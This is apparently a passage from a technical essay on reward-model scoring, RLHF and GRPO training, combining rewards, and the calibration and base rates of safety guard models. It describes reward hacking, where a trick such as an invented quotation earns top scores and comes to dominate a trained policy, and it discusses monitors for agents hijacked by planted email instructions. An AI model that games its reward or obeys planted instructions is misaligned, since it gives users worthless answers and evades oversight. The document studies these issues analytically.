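| 95.3% | 3.0 | 1.67 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.09 | 5.0 |

Suppose an update to a chatbot improves six answers, each enough that 73% of annotators prefer the new version, and worsens a seventh so badly that 99.9% prefer the old one. If each improvement counts as 1 unit, the gains total 6. The loss is 6.9 on the logistic curve, so the update does harm overall, but it is 5 on the normal curve, which makes the update a net improvement. Both curves fit these seven shares perfectly and rank the answers in each pair the same way.

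Even a well-estimated gap can be hard to interpret, because a gap of zero may mean that everyone finds the two answers equally good, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half the other. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) aims to preserve information about such disagreement by learning a distribution over several reward functions instead of one. Developers can also ask annotators how much better an answer is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", which existing methods mostly handle with ad hoc changes to the loss used for two-way comparisons.

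### Why an order is enough for picking

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this uncertainty is harmless when the reward model is used to identify good answers, because the answer with the highest true reward also has the highest score under any increasing transformation of that reward. They call the property that matters order consistency, and show that the Bradley-Terry model has it, but so do other methods. An ordinary binary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model, and they compare the two in more than 12,000 training runs.

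The argument applies especially well to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for this method. This is because, for any N answers, such a reward model gives its highest score to an answer whose true reward is the highest of the N, so no other way of choosing among them can do better. Since this holds for every possible set of N answers, it also holds on average.

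The proof does not depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores, although tiny gaps slow down the training of a language model on those scores. The scores could even follow a different increasing transformation for each prompt, because best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same prompt.

Sun and colleagues' derivation of order consistency assumes that the difference in annotators' bias between two answers is symmetric around zero. If most annotators are biased toward long answers, the reward model learns an order that includes that bias, and collecting more comparisons from the same people won't correct this.

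### Benchmark accuracy and the answer that gets picked

No real reward model orders every pair correctly. Benchmarks usually report pairwise accuracy on a fixed collection of answers, but best-of-N sampling uses only the answer the model scores highest. As N grows, that answer tends to come from further up the model's ranking.

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers contain a trick, such as an invented quotation, that makes them worthless but earns them the highest scores. If the reward model orders all other answers perfectly, its pairwise accuracy is about 98%, because about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one answer with the trick. Users see the highest-scoring of N answers, so they get a worthless one whenever any of the N contains the trick. This happens 4% of the time with N = 4 and 47% of the time with N = 64.

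Accuracy also depends on where the answers come from. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixes of comparisons between answers from the small language model they wanted to improve and comparisons between answers from a public dataset. They used a separate, stronger reward model in place of human judgement.

| Share of training prompts with the model's own answers | Accuracy on public answers | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
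|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |

A developer who chose a reward model by its results on the public answers (the first column) would have picked the one that did worst on the answers it would actually have to rank.

Benchmark accuracy still helps predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models whose training labels contained different amounts of noise. The models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance at best-of-N selection. But models with similar accuracy sometimes selected answers of substantially different quality, and adding more answers per prompt to the benchmark raised the correlation by only about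 0.05. The newer RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers, which is closer to best-of-N selection, though the answers are still fixed in advance.

### A length correction that failed under selection

Many reward models give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality. One published correction fits a smooth curve of score against length, using answers to many prompts at once, and subtracts the curve from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, each choosing among 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the correction almost eliminated the bias as measured by the correlation between score and length over all prompts together. The average absolute correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

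Picking the best of several answers, however, depends on the correlation among answers to the same prompt. The correction reduced this correlation for an older reward model, but the results for the four newer models looked quite different. The table also covers GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
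| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, three of the four depended more on length than before, and all four now favoured shorter answers. On GSM8K, the dependence grew in all four, but towards longer answers. With the first reward model in the table, the selected answer was correct on 67.9% of mathematics problems, down from 71.5%. The other accuracies changed by less than a percentage point.

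The free constant for each prompt plausibly explains this. Suppose one prompt has answers of 400 and 500 words that both score 6, and another has answers of 50 and 60 words that both score 1. Score and length have a correlation of 0.98 over all four answers, yet length makes no difference within either prompt. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line would put the 500-word answer about 1.2 points behind the 400-word one, a bias the original scores didn't have. Lamparth and colleagues also tested a correction that estimates the effect of length from long and short answers to the same prompt. It made scores depend less on length within prompts on AlpacaEval for all five reward models, and improved the selected answers for four of them.

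### Calibration on RewardBench 2

A developer can't decide from a ranking alone whether the selected answer is good enough to show or whether to generate another 64. The winning score isn't enough by itself either, partly because of the optimizer's curse and partly because its zero point is arbitrary.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured how well reward models predict which of the four answers in RewardBench 2 is correct. They used the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options, in which

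P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give the top answer a probability of 64%. Doubling all four scores raises it to 86% without changing the order. Thies and colleagues found that reward models with a lower expected calibration error also tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions, where a small slip can make the whole answer wrong. However, the formula in their appendix divides the raw scores rather than their exponentials. If their code does the same, the probabilities depend on the arbitrary constant.

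In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) fitted a two-parameter curve to convert scores from the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 into probabilities. They used 100 labelled items to fit the curve and tested it on others. On RewardBench 2, the reward model had a Brier score of 0.153 (lower is better), while two language-model judges with the same number of labels had 0.214 and 0.215. One of those judges is a product of the authors' company, which makes the reward model's lead more convincing.

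The same reward model did much worse on PPE, a benchmark that includes individual answers marked correct or incorrect. Putting its raw score through the logistic function gave a probability of 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47, and the expected calibration error was 0.455. Bradley-Terry training doesn't prevent this, because subtracting 2.3 from every score would turn a 0.90 into a 0.47 and leave the training loss unchanged. With 100 labels, the Brier score was 0.217, only slightly better than the 0.249 from predicting 0.47 for every answer. The AUROC was 0.708, which rescaling can't improve if it keeps the answers in the same order.

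Reported errors are much lower for the easier task of saying which of two answers is better. *WildReward* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 2.8% on the benchmark RM-Bench, after fitting a similar curve to score gaps on half of the data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), whose method sorts answers into bad, normal and good, reports errors on the first RewardBench of 26.7% for a baseline model and 5.2% for the best reward model.

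These benchmarks compare a reward model's scores with a fixed label, whereas Bradley-Terry training fits the scores to annotators' choices, which can differ from the label. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer the correct answer in every pair. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores the correct answer 1 point higher each time, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%. This matches the annotators exactly, but it is far too low as the probability that the higher-scoring answer is correct, because that answer is correct in every pair.

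## Training a model on reward, where the gaps between scores matter

Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, but developers also use reward models to train language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The size of this increase depends on the gaps between the scores, so two reward models that rank every answer identically can produce very different language models.

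### The penalised objective and its optimum

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution π(y) over the possible answers y to a prompt. Training starts from a model π_ref and usually maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

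To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Each answer's probability is then its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe this as a weighted geometric average of the starting model's preferences and the reward model's.

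Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the trained model gives the three answers about 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. With rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the order is the same, but the model gives the last answer over 97% of the time.

Adding 5 to every score for a prompt multiplies Z and each answer's weight by the same factor, so the answers' shares don't change. The arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores therefore does no harm here. The scale does matter, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. In the first example, it raises the best answer's share from 67% to 87%. A value of β that works well with one reward model may therefore be far too strict or too loose with another.

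As the penalty β approaches zero, the optimal model gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring answer, however large or small the gaps between scores. The gaps still matter in practice, because developers usually stop training long before the optimum and the same network has to answer every prompt. They determine how fast the model learns and which prompts it improves at the expense of others.

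### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Policy gradient methods train a model by repeatedly adjusting its policy in the direction that increases expected reward. In the simplest case, each answer has one adjustable number that controls its probability. The gradient for that number is π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 therefore give gradients 100 times smaller than rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

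Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward on the same prompt:

Var = E[(r(y) − r̄)²].

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn at random from the policy. For three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 0.67, and for rewards of 0, 1 and 5 it is 4.67. Pairwise accuracy is the same in both cases. Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a large difference in reward between two answers adds little if the policy almost never produces one of them.

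In their main theorem, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's scores. Researchers already knew that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient also can't recover quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too.

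Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow if the model gives almost equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to write. Training can be much faster with a reward model that orders nearly every pair wrongly but scores one good answer far above everything else. Razin and colleagues prove this for simplified policies that have a separate adjustable number for each answer. Their proof also assumes exact gradients, which real training only estimates.

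They then used the same five reward models to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A stronger reward model again supplied the "true" reward. They added a sixth reward model that ranked all answers as the true reward did but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the reward models' scores on a common scale, so that differences in variance reflected how well each model separated the policy's answers.

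The sixth reward model had an accuracy of 100% and a variance of 0.111. Training the policy with it raised the true reward much more slowly than using the reward model trained only on the policy's own answers, which had an accuracy of 66% on those answers and a variance of 0.630. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, even training the policy directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256, raised that reward more slowly than using one of the imperfect reward models.

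| Property of the reward model | Correlation with rise in training reward | Correlation with rise in true reward | Rank correlation with rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.714 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.762 | −0.283 | 0.200 |
| Accuracy on public answers | −0.933 | −0.507 | −0.543 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 | 0.828 |

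These correlations, measured after one pass through the prompts, come from only six reward models. The five ordinary ones rank the same by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so they can't show which of the two mattered. The negative correlations for that kind of accuracy depend on the sixth, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. The experiment proves that such reward models can exist, but it gives little evidence of how common they are.

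Razin and colleagues also stress that accuracy protects against reward hacking, in which the training reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. In long runs with the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes declined. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in the true reward.

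Multiplying every score by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold but doesn't help much. Training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, and when the variance is low, noise can dominate the estimate. Multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too, and doing so didn't change the pattern of results in Razin and colleagues' preliminary tests. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes a more complex adjustment to the rewards. But any method that widens some gaps more than others also changes the optimum, so faster training may lead to a different model.

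Developers can instead choose prompts on which the scores already differ. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a training step on a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) explains that a prompt whose answers all get the same reward gives the policy no information about which answer to prefer, so some methods drop prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. This saves computing time, but reward variance doesn't measure a prompt's importance. A prompt about a dangerous drug interaction may have low variance only because the reward model can't distinguish good advice from bad.

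### Trade-offs between prompts

An update that improves a model's answers to some prompts often worsens its answers to others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher than at the start.

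They prove that no training method that uses only comparisons between two answers to the same prompt can always select the most preferred model. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B gives the better answer to a request for a poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers model A, while another cares more about the poem and prefers model B. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they supply identical comparison data. A method that uses only this data must select the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

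The theorem covers the worst case, not how often comparisons lead to the wrong model. It also assumes that each comparison shows only which answer is better, whereas the Bradley-Terry model also infers the size of the gap from how often annotators disagree. Whitfill and Slocum object that how often annotators agree doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so both gaps look equally large.

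A developer needs cardinal feedback, meaning numbers whose gaps can be compared. Whitfill and Slocum show that two sets of rewards represent the same preferences between models exactly when you can get one from the other by multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant and then adding a constant to the rewards for each prompt. The unit must therefore be the same for all prompts, but the zero point can differ.

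To obtain such numbers, they asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. By the annotators' own accounts, each item took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. If w is the amount for moving from answer y to answer y′, training looks for rewards that minimise

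Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

A model trained this way predicted the amounts on unseen examples with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone. The amounts therefore contain learnable information that the comparisons lack. But only the first model was trained to predict amounts of money, so its lower error doesn't show that the amounts measure importance correctly.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model was better overall. In 401 trials, training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and training on comparisons, which record only the order, did so 83.3% of the time. The two methods made the same choice in 88% of trials. In the other 48 trials, the amounts led to an acceptable choice 92% of the time and the comparisons 33% of the time. These figures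 add up to more than 100% because annotators were sometimes indifferent.

In a simulation, Whitfill and Slocum labelled pairs of answers with exact score gaps from a reward model, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either the gaps or their signs. Training on the gaps gave a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 steps than training on the signs did after 14,000. Real annotators don't supply exact gaps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit. The results with the human data were more modest:

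| Result on held-out data | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

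One would expect this pattern if the amounts direct training towards important prompts. But several of the accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for this experiment. The size of the advantage also depends heavily on β. Weighted by stated amount, it was 28 percentage points at β = 0.01, 4 points at 0.1 and 5 points at 0.25.

### Whether money measures importance

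Money has a natural unit, but Whitfill and Slocum have to assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to an annotator however much they have already spent. Richer annotators may also offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in scale caused by wealth. It also removes real differences in judgment, because an annotator who considers most of the errors serious ends up with the same spread as one who considers most of them trivial.

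The annotators didn't actually pay the amounts they named, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments were broadly similar. If annotators exaggerated every amount by the same factor, such as 2, the trade-offs would not change. Exaggeration would distort the trade-offs only if it were greater for some kinds of improvement than for others, for example if annotators named a large sum for safety because it seemed the responsible thing to do.

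A more serious problem is that people pay for what benefits them. Someone might pay to keep an answer that helps them harass a neighbour. The theorem is about the developer's preferences between models, and five annotators' willingness to pay for better answers is an imperfect substitute for those preferences. A developer who cares about harm to third parties would have to ask about it separately.

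There is little evidence on whether annotators are consistent with one another. Their congruence was about 67% on a small set of examples that several of them labelled. Whitfill and Slocum don't define congruence, so it is unclear whether the annotators agreed on the amounts or only on which answer was better. Annotators received bonuses for congruence, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would write. Each training example has a single annotator, so the model can't distinguish one person's unusual opinion from a widely shared one. This noise matters less if it averages out over thousands of examples. The 401 trials suggest that individual annotators' amounts fit their own overall judgements fairly well, but they don't show that different annotators use the same scale.

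### Standardising rewards within a prompt

A widely used training algorithm discards most of this information about importance. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt and converts each reward r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

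Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 and rewards of 100, 200 and 300. Developers can therefore ignore a reward model's arbitrary constant and scale, and prompts whose rewards vary little still produce a usable signal.

However, every prompt then gets its own unit, a change that alters preferences between models in Whitfill and Slocum's framework. If the better answer avoids a typing error on one prompt and a fatal dose on another, both prompts can produce the same advantages. Vojnovic and Yun point out that in groups of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so they preserve only the order of the rewards. Larger groups retain some information about the relative gaps within a prompt. For example,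 rewards of 0, 1 and 5 become advantages of −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39.

Standardising also weakens the connection between the size of a gap and the final policy. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.01, with β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library. Under the penalised objective, the better answer ends up with a probability of 56%. Vojnovic and Yun's formulas for GRPO give 98% with groups of two and over 99.9% with very large groups. A gap of 1 or 100 would give the same GRPO figures. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation σ acts like replacing β with βσ, and σ shrinks as the policy settles on one answer, so the penalty for drift weakens. GRPO's penalty also has a slightly different form. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting it, and subtracting the mean without dividing by σ, gives an optimum like that of the usual objective.

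When answers are either right or wrong, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the success rate p, because the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups GRPO gives a small improvement in p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops this division and weights all improvements equally.

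Small differences can also be noise or one person's taste. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, with rewards based on how many of up to 40 people had named each item. Standardising the rewards could give a recommendation that matched one person's choice the same advantage as one that matched all 40. One training run became unstable, but another worked well once the researchers controlled the length of the lists. They describe the result as a worst case. Standardising within each prompt improved results for their 2-billion-parameter model, so it can be worth using despite the information it loses.

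The damage is clearest when the answer is a probability. Suppose it rains on 80% of days like today, and the policy's two sampled forecasts are 80% and 90%. A forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The 90% forecast scores 0.12 higher if it rains and 0.69 lower if it stays dry. On average it scores 0.04 lower, so the raw reward correctly favours the 80% forecast. Standardising the two rewards makes both gaps the same size. The 90% forecast still scores higher on 80% of days, so training pushes the policy towards overconfidence.

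Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in simulated data with 20 types of question. GRPO trained the policy to answer 1% for every type with a true probability below one half and 99% for every type above it. The policy's expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division, though 75% of its yes-or-no predictions were correct in both cases. The division also lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.75, because types with different probabilities received the same forecast and could no longer be ranked. The result was similar for a 4-billion-parameter language model trained to predict the outcomes of gene experiments, with a calibration error of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports the same pattern for a larger model that forecasts events, under two different scoring rules.

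The final policy can shift in other tasks too. For a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated that standardising moves the point where training settles by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the prediction.

### Adding several rewards together

Developers often want a model to be helpful, harmless and concise at once, so they score each quality separately and add the scores:

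r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K.

The weights w only make sense if the scores have known units. Suppose answer A scores 8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer B scores 6 and 0.9. With equal weights, A wins by 8.2 to 6.9. If the safety scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, B would win by 15 to 10, even though the ranking on each quality would be the same.

Reward models trained on comparisons share a unit that measures agreement among annotators. A gap of 1 between two scores predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer the higher-scoring answer. If annotators agree more about spelling than about safety, the spelling scores will be further apart and will count for more when the scores are added.

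Standardising the sum doesn't solve this. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that the components with the highest variance can dominate both the sum and the resulting advantage, whatever weights the developer intended. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that a reward with a large scale can also dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, even if it is only weakly correlated with the other rewards, and proposes a denominator based on correlations instead. Adding the rewards before standardising them also hides which trade-off an answer makes. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any answers in a group that have the same weighted sum. If helpfulness and safety have equal weights, an answer that gains a point of helpfulness and loses a point of safety therefore gets the same advantage as one that does the reverse.

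*GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward within the group before adding them, then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts. A safety score from 0 to 1 and a helpfulness score from 0 to 10 then have equal influence if their weights are equal. But the common unit is one standard deviation among the sampled answers to that prompt. Suppose a group contains two answers, which score 8 and 6 for helpfulness, and 0.90 and 0.91 for safety. Each answer is better on one quality, so with equal weights their totals are both zero, as they would be if the safety scores were 0.01 and 0.99. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO as still an implicit way of weighting rewards. Someone has to decide how much helpfulness a given amount of safety is worth, because that can't be worked out from a standard deviation.

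### Curbing extreme scores and anchoring them to quality

The optimal policy weights each of the starting model's answers by e^(r/β), so a rare answer with an inflated score can become the most common one. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers uses a trick that fools the reward model, all other answers score 0, and β is 1. If the trick scores 5, the optimal policy uses it in 13% of its answers. If it scores 10, the share is 96%. Best-of-N sampling would give the same result in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores.

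Bradley-Terry training encourages such extremes, because its loss on each pair keeps falling as the gap widens. A reward model computes its score by combining its internal representation of an answer with a set of weights that is the same for every answer. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the gaps grew because the representations of preferred and rejected answers moved apart during training, much further for some pairs than for others. The overall size of the weights hardly changed.

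Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the square of the average reward in each batch of training examples. Reward models trained this way were over 5% more accurate on the difficult comparisons in RM-Bench. A language model trained on their scores wrote answers 40% shorter on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and its win rate rose by 7%. The penalty pulls the average score towards zero but doesn't limit individual scores directly, since 10 and −10 average to zero. The evidence that it curbs extreme scores is therefore empirical. A score of zero means only that an answer is average for the training data, and such an answer may still be unacceptable.

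Another approach is to trust a high score less when it is uncertain. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) notes that scores vary with raters' opinions and biases even when people give them directly, and proposes a more cautious training objective that accounts for the uncertainty of each reward. In one of its examples, the chance of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one fell from 39% to 0.15% with this objective. The method relies on a good estimate of the uncertainty, and if a trick earns an undeserved high score every time, that score may not look uncertain.

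*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tries to give the scores a fixed meaning. The reward model assigns probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9, and its score is their weighted average. During training, labels of bad, normal and good steer an answer's rating towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. The researchers tested the model on 100 answers that experts had chosen as clearly good and 100 as clearly bad. Without the quality labels, good answers mostly scored above 5 and bad ones below 5. With the labels, the scores moved into the intended ranges of 7–9 for good answers and 1–3 for bad ones.

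A developer could use such scores to reject answers below 4, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores don't allow. Training also depends on the gaps between scores. The weighted average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, though the labels don't show that turning a bad answer into a normal one is worth as much as polishing a good one. A dangerous dosage error and a clumsy poem could both score 2, and training would then reward fixing either one equally.

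## Safety classifiers, thresholds and rare harms

A reward score rarely shows whether an answer is dangerous or only clumsy. To block dangerous material, developers usually run a separate guard model, a language model that labels each user request or answer as safe or unsafe. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of harm.

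### From two words to a score

A guard model reads a text along with a safety policy and then predicts the next word of its own reply, which should be "safe" or "unsafe". Like any language model, it computes a raw number z, called a logit, for every word it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the two relevant logits into a probability and ignore all other words:

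P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe).

As in the Bradley-Terry model, σ is the logistic function and only the gap matters. A gap of 7, for example, gives 99.9%.

Training widens these gaps because, as with a reward model, a wider gap in the right direction always lowers the loss on a single example. If seven of ten annotators consider a text unsafe and the dataset records only the majority's label, the loss on that text is lower when the classifier predicts a 99.9% chance that it is unsafe than when it predicts 70%. Conflicting labels on similar texts would limit the gaps, but a large network can often tell those texts apart and fit each label separately.

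Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that a model trained only to predict a one-word verdict can rely on any fragment that separates the two classes. When they showed guard models a set of test prompts a tenth at a time, the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared, such as "credit card details". Liu and colleagues found that the original Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 76% when its whole input was a blank space, and 18% when it was the single word "unsafe".

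### The share of alarms that are real

Even a guard model with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are real, which researchers call precision, depends on the base rate π:

precision = π · sensitivity / (π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · false-positive rate).

Suppose a guard model has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and checks a million requests.

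| | 1 in 100 is harmful | 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 100 |
| Real alarms | 9,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 49% | 0.9% |

The AUROC is the same in both columns because it compares a random harmful request with a random harmless one, however many there are of each. For half the alarms to be real at the lower base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take more than 31,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

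Computer security teams have long had this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) traces the argument to Axelsson's work on intrusion detection and cites measurements from a security centre with 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were true attacks, or between 2 and 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason, so many of the unhelpful alerts weren't detector errors.

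The problem is hard to see in test sets because attacks are far more common in them than in real traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised AI agents, such as agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in an email. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879. About half of their test set consisted of attacks, and at that rate about 80% of the detector's alarms would be real. At an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real, or about one for every 12 false alarms.

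The detector's precision also depends on the type of harmless traffic. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those that resembled attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless traffic were ordinary and 3.9% if all of it resembled attacks.

Precision can also differ between detectors that rank equally well. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a published monitor for AI agents, with two language models on recorded agent sessions. The AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the Llama version flagged 17% of harmless sessions and the Claude version 4%, so if 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

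One remedy is to check only where attacks are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, and reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates because the true one is rarely known. Adding a second check also raises precision. If a second guard model had the same error rates as the one in the table and made its errors independently, 47% of the requests that both models flagged would be harmful at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Those requests would include 90% of all harmful requests. The actual gain is probably smaller, because guard models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

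### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A single score also changes its meaning with the base rate. Suppose a guard model is calibrated on a balanced dataset, half harmful and half harmless, so that 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm for a text with score s are

s / (1 − s) = [P(score | harmful) / P(score | harmless)] × π₀ / (1 − π₀),

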